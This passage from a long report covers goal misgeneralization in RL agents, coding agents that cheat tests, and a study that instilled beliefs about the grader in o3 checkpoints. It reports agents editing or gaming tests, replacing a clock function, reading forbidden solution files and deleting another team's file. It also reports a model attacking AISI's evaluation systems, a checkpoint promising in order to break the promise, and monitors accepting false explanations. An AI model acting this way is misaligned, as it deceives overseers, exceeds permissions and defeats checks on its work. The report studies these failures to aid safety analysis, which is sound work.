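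The agents' choices were regular enough to predict without running every test. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, based on three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. They also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. For a safety case, however, a method that gets about one pair in ten wrong can suggest where to test first but cannot replace the tests.

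Brown and Young found that preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that the second target did not have, so the analyst's list has to cover the whole training history. Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, the reverse of what Koch and colleagues saw with the yellow star, so the analyst cannot use a general rule to predict which features an agent will favour. Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used a single network design. Given the seed effects that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, any one agent's preferences may be partly due to chance.

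The search's main weakness is that someone has to think of the features. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that collected apples, and shields against monsters, in short episodes where monsters were always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. The list needed to include episode length, which isn't visible on the screen. For a language model in training, the feature may even be what the model believes its grader wants.

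Some methods propose features for the analyst to consider. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm to compare training images with images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without using any rewards from those levels. It produced two hypotheses about what earned the reward, in effect "the coin" and "the right-hand end". A person picked the correct one by choosing between two pictures, and after further training the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued both hypotheses, with no human choice, collected it in 65.42%. But the 50 levels already contained the trigger, so the method helps interpret an unfamiliar situation only after someone or something has found it.

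Another possibility is to train a program that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose decisions form a tree of simple tests. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner of a room and the lava was always in the same place. People could see from the tree that the agent had not learned the general task, and tests with the goal or lava moved later confirmed it. The agent got stuck in those tests, which looks more like a loss of skill than goal misgeneralization, usually defined as the skilful pursuit of a wrong goal. Reading a policy is also practical only while the tree stays small.

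### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to find the separating levels without naming any features. It relies on regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the score the agent actually gets:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

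Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the coin (or, in these experiments, a piece of cheese) is outside its usual place in a fraction α of levels. An agent that always goes to the usual place then averages at most α below the best possible score. If α is 0.001, that gap is at most a thousandth, and training that stops that close to the optimum may well produce this agent.

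Minimax regret training adds an adversary that chooses the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to keep that worst case low. If the agent always runs to the corner, the adversary will choose levels with the cheese elsewhere, where the agent's regret can be close to 1, so it no longer looks nearly perfect. If the agent's regret is at most 0.01 on every level the adversary could choose, its average regret is also at most 0.01 on any mix of those levels, including whichever mix it encounters after release. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can fail and that minimax regret training provides this guarantee.

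The guarantee assumes an adversary that always finds the worst levels, though a slightly less capable adversary weakens it only in proportion. Practical methods store levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on those. The researchers compared two such methods with ordinary training in three games in which a mouse moves through a maze, varying the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

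With ordinary training, the mouse pursued the wrong goal in two of the games until the share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough. So engineers cannot assume that the 2% that worked for CoinRun will work for other tasks. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method worked at 1%, and some worked well below that. The most advanced version, which also edited levels and received the exact best score for each level, was highly robust in all three games at every share above zero.

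The exact best score on a level can be known only in a small game. The practical alternative is to estimate it using the best score the agent has achieved on that level, but this failed in the game with keys and chests. The agent seldom did well by chance on the separating levels, so the estimate was too low and those levels appeared to offer little room for improvement. The more advanced method then did worse than ordinary training.

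In ISO's terms, the adversary searches area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, and turns what it finds into training material. It can search only the levels that the simulator can produce. When the training mix contained no separating levels, the method succeeded only if its edits could create them. The method also needs a reward that is correct in strange situations, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers are likely to have got the reward wrong there. Instead of naming features, the analyst has to build a simulator that can vary them, which is harder for a pedestrian's intentions than for a coin's position.

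### A goal or only a habit?

A sceptic could say that the agent has no goal, and so no wrong goal, and that it only learned to press "right" and to jump when something is in the way. Koch and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they replaced the end wall with one that the agent could pass through, the agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. An agent whose goal was to be at the end of the level, or at the wall, would have stopped or turned back.

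The network also had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on it. The critic and the part of the network that chose the moves had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes it harder to describe the agent as having a single goal.

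Other evidence suggests that at least some agents pursue goals. Koch and colleagues describe a statistical test of whether a path is better explained by pursuit of a destination or by fixed reactions to whatever is directly ahead. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 for pursuit on grid paths that always led to the goal's old location, and 0.07 on paths that followed one memorised route and otherwise wandered at random. But the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger worlds, so the result is only weak evidence about the CoinRun agent. The orderly preferences that Brown and Young reported are better evidence because they come from trained agents facing choices that training had never rewarded, though only in simple mazes.

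The dispute makes no difference to the analysis of the moved coin, because both readings give the same trigger, behaviour and repair, and Shah's definition requires only that a goal describe what the agent does. The readings predict different behaviour in a level where the way to the end first leads left. An agent with a habit of moving right would get stuck there, while one that pursues the end of the level would go round. This difference affects how severe the hazard is and which measures will work, since a barrier that stops an agent with a habit may only delay one that can look for another route. Analysts can add "moving right" and "getting to the end" to the list of pairs to separate. Until they have tested the agent in such a level, they should assume that it will find a way round.

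## Coding agents that pass tests without doing the task

The CoinRun agent received only screen images, so nobody could tell it to collect the coin. A coding agent uses a language model, so it can be given a written task, such as fixing a bug. It then reads files, edits them and runs commands until it submits its work. If it does something nobody wanted, engineers can add an instruction forbidding that behavior and run the agent again. The result helps them determine whether the behavior came from a gap in the instructions or from something the agent learned in training.

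### How tests stand in for the task

Developers usually judge an agent's code with automated tests, short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with an expected value. For a function that recognises prime numbers, one test might expect "yes" for 7 and another "no" for 8. A function that answers correctly for 7 and 8 but returns nonsense for every other number passes both. An agent that can edit the test files can pass even more easily, by changing the expected values or deleting the tests.

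Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking, or cheating. NIST, the US standards institute, traces them to reinforcement learning, in which models can settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward unless developers design the training tasks carefully. Weak tests are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks in which three models were told to look for ways to pass without solving the task and could not see the test code. They succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. Because the models were told to look for shortcuts, this figure measures how many tests have a weakness, not how often agents exploit one unasked.

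In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that models had cheated in its evaluations. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) recounts one case, in which OpenAI's o3 tricked the scoring software by replacing the function that reads the clock. If a score depends on speed, a program that controls the clock can appear fast however long it takes. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) attributes the cheating to misalignment, because the models know that users do not want it and "cheat anyway".

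An agent can also pass every test without cheating and still write poor code. In the same document, METR describes a small set of real software tasks on which an agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed human review.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

A coding agent can pass an ordinary test by doing the task or by taking a shortcut, and someone has to read the code to find out which. Zhong and colleagues made it impossible to pass honestly by having a language model alter the tests so that they contradicted the written task. They did this for 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which consists of real bugs in large software projects, and 103 single-function puzzles from LiveCodeBench.

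In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong, so a test might require 3 where the correct answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, a second test requires a different result for the same input. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that the known correct solution or the unchanged code could pass. They had no standard solutions for checking the LiveCodeBench tasks.

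The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, and they received a report of the failed tests after each attempt. Their instructions were to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. Any pass therefore broke the instructions, so the ideal score was 0%.

An altered test is a component fault, since it no longer checks what it is supposed to check. But an agent that reported the bad test would do no harm, so the fault is only a triggering condition for an agent that otherwise works as built.

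Zhong and colleagues tested eight models: four from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini), three Claude models from Anthropic (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1), and Qwen3-Coder. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases, Sonnet 3.7 in 70%, Opus 4.1 in 54% and Sonnet 4 in 48%. On the one-off puzzles, GPT-5 cheated in only 2.9% of cases.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, although the instructions forbade this in capital letters. The OpenAI models used more varied methods. GPT-5 once passed two contradictory tests by creating a value that counted as equal to any text. Other programs checked for a test's exact input, or counted the test's calls and changed their answer on the second one.

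The researchers then varied the conditions, mainly on the conflicting versions:

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions replace loose ones | GPT-5, puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| | o3, puzzles | Over 85% | 33% |
| | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| | Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| Repeated submissions with feedback | Average of the models, SWE-bench | 33% | 38% |
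| An option to call for human help | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

Even the loosest instructions for the puzzles prohibited changing the tests. They also told the agent to both implement the written description and pass all tests, which was impossible. Removing the instruction to pass all tests still left GPT-5 and o3 above 85%. Telling the agent what to do when a test contradicted the description did help.

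Giving agents a way to call for help showed that part of the problem was in the setup. The strict instructions told agents to stop at a flawed test, but the program running them required a fixed number of turns and returned every failed submission. Like Waymo's two rules for school buses, these requirements conflicted over whether to stop or continue. When an agent could call for help and end the task by submitting a set phrase, most of GPT-5's and o3's cheating disappeared. The option made much less difference for Opus 4.1.

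Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero. This was almost bound to happen, because an agent that cannot see a wrong expected value can match it only by guessing. It also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores and worked well against Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests, but an agent could still write code that recognised a particular test.

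### Why the 2026 scores are not comparable

The figures for newer models can look far better. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are quite uncertain, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

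GPT-5's 76% and the 0.8% figure can't be compared directly, because the two tests measure different things. ImpossibleBench contains only tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly, and it counts only passes. Gray Swan uses ordinary tasks and counts a wider range of behaviour, including tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one of its scenarios, an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

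*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) shows that measured cheating rates depend heavily on the test. Roth and colleagues ran four models from 2026 on ImpossibleBench, and each cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. The same four cheated on at most 2% of tasks in *EvilGenie*, which Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built from programming problems with easy ways to cheat. Gray Swan reports a rate of 14.1% for one of the four, Claude Opus 5. These results are no evidence that newer models have stopped cheating on impossible tasks, though the settings may have differed from those of 2025.

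Splitting failures by trigger, as engineers do for cars, explains how such different figures can all be right. ImpossibleBench estimates how often an agent cheats when one particular trigger is present, not how often that trigger comes up in everyday use. If 1 real task in 200 had a test that contradicted the description, and an agent cheated on 76% of those, it would cheat for this reason on 0.38% of all its tasks. Gray Swan's average doesn't give the everyday rate either, because nobody has shown that its 25 scenarios occur in the same proportions in real work.

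### Candidate triggering conditions

A task can also be impossible by accident. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cybersecurity test that the institute, a UK government body, had misconfigured, making it unsolvable. The model being tested kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

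Difficulty alone triggers cheating less reliably. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave five models word games and puzzles with a hidden solution file and an exploitable bug, and the models generally cheated more as the games got harder. Zhong and colleagues, however, found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. The results may differ because the shortcut in the games stayed equally easy as honest play got harder, whereas an agent in a large software project has to understand the code before it can cheat well.

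What agents know about the grader also affects whether they cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

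A teammate's cheating is hard to identify as a trigger in a hazard analysis because the agents create it while they work. An analyst who lists triggers beforehand will not find it in the task or the test files.

Permission is unclear when an agent can access something but hasn't been told whether it may use it. Roth and colleagues created this situation by adding a folder with the reference solution and the tests to 89 programming tasks. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not explicitly forbid reading them.

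| Candidate trigger | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | Zhong and colleagues: GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one-off SWE-bench tasks. AISI: a model attacked the evaluation systems | Nobody knows how often real tasks are impossible |
| Conflicting instructions | Zhong and colleagues: saying what to do in a conflict cut GPT-5's rate on puzzles from 92% to 1% | Removing the order to pass all tests did not help |
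| Visible grader | Zhong and colleagues: almost no cheating with hidden tests. Vaid: 33% cheated when passing visible tests was enough | Hiding the tests removes the opportunity, and perhaps not the tendency |
| Unclear permission | Roth and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs without a rule | Opening a file does not prove that the agent used it |
| A teammate's cheat | Vaid: 94% cheated after seeing an accepted one | Applies only to agents that share their work |

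Reports from users suggest that unclear permission may matter more in practice than altered tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 237 of them as unauthorised access and 45 as test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports, and users probably notice a missing file sooner than an altered test.

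### Does a plain prohibition end it?

When an agent cheats only because nobody told it not to, the failure is a specification gap that a clear prohibition should fix. If it understands the prohibition and still cheats, the cause is what it learned.

Roth and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They ran five agents on the 89 tasks with the added folder, under five conditions that differed only in one instruction. Background software recorded every access to the planted files. With no added instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of runs. A warning to avoid an unspecified "hacking vulnerability" reduced this to 15.9%, and a warning about an information leak reduced it to 5.7%. When the instruction prohibited accessing files with solutions or tests, the model never opened them.

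For this agent and this shortcut, the missing rule explains the behaviour well. With no violations in 89 runs, the true rate could still be up to about 3.3%, at 95% confidence. One run without a rule is also consistent with this explanation. In that run, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the reference solution, and offered to redo the task without it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, opened the files in 47.7% of runs without an instruction and still did so in 16.3% of runs when the instruction named the folder and told it not to read the contents. A missing rule cannot explain the latter runs. With the general warning, the rate was 59.8%, higher than with no instruction, but with fewer than 90 runs per condition, that increase may be chance.

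An agent that obeys the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose falls between these two cases. GLM-5.2, under the same ban on reading the folder, ran scripts from it and then reasoned that the ban covered reading files but perhaps not running them. Engineers could call this a gap and write "do not read, run or copy", but they would then have to anticipate every other action they want to forbid.

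It is often hard to tell whether an agent understood a prohibition. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that agents sometimes ignore instructions while referring to them in their written reasoning. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it. These are the clearest cases against the gap explanation. But AISI also found that models often wrote nothing about the cheating beforehand, and that when asked afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time. Some may have misread the rules, and others may have made up an excuse.

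Whether strict instructions prevent cheating depends on the task as well as the model. With strict instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 1% of the puzzles and 54% of the SWE-bench tasks. An engineer who tested the prohibition only on the puzzles would have concluded that a better instruction solves the problem. Most of the remaining SWE-bench cheating disappeared when GPT-5 could call for help, so the lack of that option was a second gap that explains much of it. GPT-5 still cheated on 9% of the SWE-bench tasks, which is harder to attribute to a gap because it had clear instructions and could call for help.

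Even if an explicit prohibition stops the behavior, training may still have contributed to it. A contractor who found the answer key in a client's folder would probably ask before using it. An agent that uses whatever nobody has forbidden has learned a poor rule about permission, and it will apply that rule in other tasks too. It therefore makes sense for the analyst to record both the missing instruction and the learned tendency that made the omission matter.

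### Rewriting the instruction, changing the test or retraining

Adding an instruction is the easiest fix. In the puzzle experiment, the strict wording had no statistically significant effect on scores for the original tasks. But precise prohibitions work only for shortcuts that engineers have already identified. For unknown ones, they can give only a general warning, which roughly halved the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol and lowered it from 44.9% to 25.0% for GLM-5.2. When agents opened the planted files despite that warning, half of the first violations came in the first quarter of the run. These early violations were not a last resort, so an instruction to keep trying honestly for longer would probably fail to prevent many of them.

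Changing the test or its surroundings works even on an agent that ignores instructions. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple hardening of the environment cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points (87.7% in relative terms), which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, while agents completed as many tasks as before. Like keeping Waymo's cars off roads that may flood, hardening removes the opportunity but leaves the tendency in place, so the agent will behave as before wherever a test is still weak. Thaman also found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks had higher rates on harder ones, so engineers who harden only the tests that agents have already exploited may miss exploits that appear on harder tasks.

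In Vaid's experiments with teams of agents, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Rejecting bad work after the whole team has seen it is therefore a weak safeguard, and the check should come before the work enters the shared record.

Retraining is the only one of the three repairs that could also work against shortcuts nobody has thought of. AISI calls it the more fundamental fix but expects it to be difficult. Every model AISI tested attempted to cheat, but more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, which gives some reason to think training matters. In ImpossibleBench, the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Neither comparison shows which part of the training made the difference.

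Retraining also needs a grader that can recognise cheating. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models as monitors, which caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on puzzles but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. One monitor accepted an agent's explanation that its code preserved "backward compatibility", although the code did the opposite of what the task required. If developers trained an agent against such a monitor, they would penalise the cheats the monitor caught and keep rewarding those it missed. That could strengthen reward-seeking, because the agent would get the most reward by learning what the monitor accepts.

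## OpenAI's o3 under training: a trigger in the model's beliefs

A model that has learned to please its grader behaves the same as a model that does what its users want, as long as the grader rewards what users want. Their behavior differs only when the model believes that the grader rewards something other than what the users or developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created that belief in OpenAI's o3 and observed whether the model followed the grader or the users or developers.

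The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which studies misaligned behaviour in AI models. They used four checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run trained o3's capabilities and included no safety training, so none of the four is the model OpenAI released. "Belief" here means information that the model acts on, whether or not the model mentions it.

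### Changing a belief without changing the task

The easiest way to tell a model what its grader wants is to write it in the prompt, but capable models often suspect a test. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, the model treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer. They therefore put the information into further training (finetuning), in five steps:

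1. They chose two coding habits that exclude each other and make no difference to whether a program works, such as single and double quotation marks.
2. They invented a world in which the grader rewards single quotes and OpenAI's leadership wants double quotes, and another with the preferences swapped.
3. A language model turned each world into about 9,200 documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. These describe what the grader and the leadership want but never how AI models behave, so o3 had no behaviour to imitate.
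4. They trained one copy of the checkpoint on each set of documents.
5. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and counted how often each used single quotes.

Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the result as a difference between two rates. For this example it is:

grader gap = rate of single quotes when the grader wants them and leadership does not − rate of single quotes when leadership wants them and the grader does not

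If the two copies use single quotes in 70% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means leadership has more influence. A model that ignores both has a gap near zero.

An earlier version of the method failed because it described only one authority at a time. One test model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. Describing two authorities with opposite wishes removes the ambiguity about which one the model is trying to please.

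The full experiment used three coding habits and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law that served as a control. Four authorities form six pairs, so each checkpoint needed 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 retrained copies.

The researchers first tried the method on models whose preferences they knew. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because its training had been the least successful. The method also picked out a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained until it cheated on tests. For one coding habit, that version's average grader gap was 86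 points, against 33 for the original model.

### From the early to the late checkpoint

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest o3 checkpoints in all three pairs that set the grader against another authority. The three pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply been better at absorbing documents, all six pairs should have changed. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks, but on two of the four main sets it was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

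Højmark and colleagues then replaced quotation marks with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. A supervisor makes the model promise not to use a file-editing tool, and the model cannot complete its coding task without that tool. The figures below show how often it broke the promise, in about 300 runs per condition:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
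|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high in the left-hand condition as in the right-hand one at the early checkpoint, and about 68 times as high at the late checkpoint.

The late checkpoint's rate of broken promises was already about 87% before it saw any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. The large change came from teaching it the opposite belief, that the grader rewards honesty. It then kept its promise in 91% of runs, even though it had also learned that leadership wanted the task finished. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because so much text about honesty made promises more prominent.

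The gap was also small early in training and large late in training in a second test, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports or face negative consequences. In one run, which the researchers picked to illustrate the promise test, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then concluded that the grader would not pass an honest refusal, and made the promise in order to break it.

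### A belief as a triggering condition

ISO's causal model can describe this case:

training never separated "what the grader rewards" from "what the developers want" + the model believes that the two now differ → it makes a promise and breaks it → the supervisor relies on the promise → harm

The task, the tool and the supervisor are identical in both conditions. An analyst who catalogued tasks by programming language, difficulty and available tools would record them as one scenario. The catalogue would not explain why the model broke its promise in 87% of runs in one condition and 9% in the other.

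Rain makes a useful comparison, since it can also change how a fault-free system behaves:

| | Rain | A belief about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| How to detect it | A rain sensor, or a look out of the window | Indirectly, from the model's written reasoning, its internal activity or paired experiments |
| How to produce it in a test | Spray water on a test track | Retrain the model, because it may not believe a prompt |
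| How often it occurs in use | Weather records | Nobody knows |
| How to keep the system away from it | Do not drive in rain | Try to keep the model from forming the belief |
| Effect of testing | None on the weather | The model may notice the test and revise the belief |

Internal states have caused problems in simpler machines too. Waymo's cars drove past school buses when their software determined, perhaps wrongly, that the cars were in the way. Waymo's engineers had designed that judgement as a step in the program, so they knew where to look for it, whereas nobody designed a step in o3 that records what the grader rewards.

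A sceptic could reply that something outside the model must produce the belief, so analysts could list those external causes instead. This works in some cases. When asked for a random odd number, a late o3 checkpoint found stray data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. Stray scoring data, test files and grading scripts therefore belong in the catalogue of triggers.

Such a list will still be incomplete, because the belief can also come from earlier training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Those signs appeared even where neither the prompt nor anything the model wrote mentioned grading.

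Developers could also try to remove the trigger by keeping information about grading out of the model's training data. In a forum comment, *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) supports removing details of particular training environments but warns against removing general knowledge about graders. At present, models may follow automated graders to the letter partly because they recognise them, and treat people's requests more sensibly. A model that could no longer tell the two apart might apply the same literal compliance to everyone. Removing the trigger could then spread the behaviour instead of preventing it, though Puria does not expect this to be the most likely result.

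### Why adding training scenarios may not help

Moving some of the coins repaired the CoinRun agent because an agent that ran past them lost reward. No new scenario can repair a reward-seeking model in this way if the model predicts its grader correctly, because it will do whatever the grader rewards in that scenario. The model loses reward only when its prediction is wrong, and the loss mainly teaches it to predict the grader better.

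Researchers have begun to describe mathematically how such traits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij wrote with colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, is an older relation of this kind, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models. In its general form it is:

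change in average s = Cov(w, s) + E(w × Δs)

Here s is how strongly an output shows the trait, and w is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance, Cov(w, s), is positive when training raises the probability of the outputs that show the trait. The last term is the average change in the trait within each output, weighted by w. It is zero for a trait visible in the finished text, because the same text always shows it to the same degree.

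Suppose a model considers its grader in 20% of its answers. Those answers earn the reward 80% of the time, and the others earn it 60% of the time. If each training step scales an answer's probability in proportion to its reward, the share rises to 25% after one step and 31% after two, although nobody rewarded thinking about the grader. If both kinds of answer succeed equally often, the covariance between considering the grader and earning the reward is zero, and the share stays at 20%. An accurate grader may therefore stop reward-seeking from spreading without removing any of it.

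*Trait Hitchhiking* includes a small demonstration with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of the actions, but traits that correlated positively with this quality still became more common during training, and traits that correlated negatively became rarer.

*Physics of RL*, which presents a toy mathematical model, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning also makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, even a very rare habit of reasoning about reward could come to dominate if the training was varied enough.

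A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose developers divide 100,000 training runs equally among N environments. In each environment, the model uses a method specific to that environment in half of the runs and works out what the grader rewards in 1 run in 1,000. Assume both approaches succeed equally often, and that practice in meeting the grader's criteria carries over completely between environments.

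| Environments | Practice for each specific method | Practice in pleasing the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 runs | 100 runs |
| 500 | 100 runs | 100 runs |
| 10,000 | 5 runs | 100 runs |

Beyond 500 environments, the model practices pleasing the grader more than any specific method. If it had started out pleasing the grader a tenth as often, the threshold would be 5,000 environments.

This is a problem for developers because adding scenarios is the standard response to goal misgeneralization. Each added scenario may correct a narrow mistake, such as running to the end of the level, while favouring a broad one that no added scenario can expose. However, variety also favours good general strategies. Reading the task carefully and doing what the user meant works in every scenario too, and it earns as much reward as pleasing the grader whenever the grader is accurate. Training favours reward-seeking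 when graders make mistakes that a model can predict, so developers who add scenarios with hastily written tests probably run the greatest risk.

The o3 experiment does not test this hypothesis, because its checkpoints differ in how long they were trained, not in how varied the training was. To test it directly, researchers could train two copies of a model with the same amount of compute, one on few environments and one on many, and compare their grader gaps.

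### Are the instilled beliefs too artificial?

The 87% and 9% figures are poor estimates of how o3 would behave in ordinary use. The models learned about their grader from thousands of invented documents that all made the same point, which no real model does. The researchers also changed the usual training recipe so that the models would recall the new information more readily, and even then the models did not always recall it during tasks. The documents for the honesty tests described situations much like the tests themselves. The researchers did not broadly check whether the retraining had changed the models in other ways.

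Artificial rain on a test track has the same weakness, since it shows how the car behaves in rain but not how often it rains. The difference between the checkpoints is also harder to dismiss than the individual rates, because both checkpoints received the same documents.

*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) reports similar behaviour without any instilled belief. In one training task, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 knew that the published answer was wrong but suspected that the answer key would reward it anyway. This suspicion was the trigger, and the model sometimes chose the answer it expected to score well.

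It is much less certain that reinforcement learning generally produces this sensitivity. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in ways that matter, or the documents may have influenced Olmo too little. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked reliably. Their evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run of one model family, tested mostly on short programming tasks.

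## Estimating and repairing rare failures in language models

Suppose a developer tests a chat model on 10,000 prompts that represent ordinary use and finds no harmful answer. By the Poisson formula that engineers use for false braking, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that would be about 3,000 harmful answers a day. To show with the same confidence that there is at most one a day, the developer would need to test about 30 million prompts without a failure and judge every answer correctly.

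### What a clean test result can show

Ordinary test sets of a few hundred prompts can give good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how well a clean result, meaning no failures, distinguishes between models on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If the models fail on 1 prompt in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean result is about 14 times as likely from the safer model. But suppose one model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and a safer one on 1 in 2,000. The first has a 59% chance of a clean result and the second 77%, so a clean result barely helps to tell them apart.

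Developers also need to report how many tests they ran. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a published failure rate of 0% may not mean zero failures if the number of tests or the rounding rule is missing. A rate of 0.4% rounds to 0%, but at 10 million uses a day it would produce 40,000 failures each day.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which adds to the problem because a prompt that gets a refusal once may get a harmful answer the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request,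 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

Repeating a prompt a few times is not enough to reveal rare failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model showed no failure in three answers. But a prompt that fails once in 1,000 answers will pass all three times 99.7% of the time.

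### Forecasting the worst prompt

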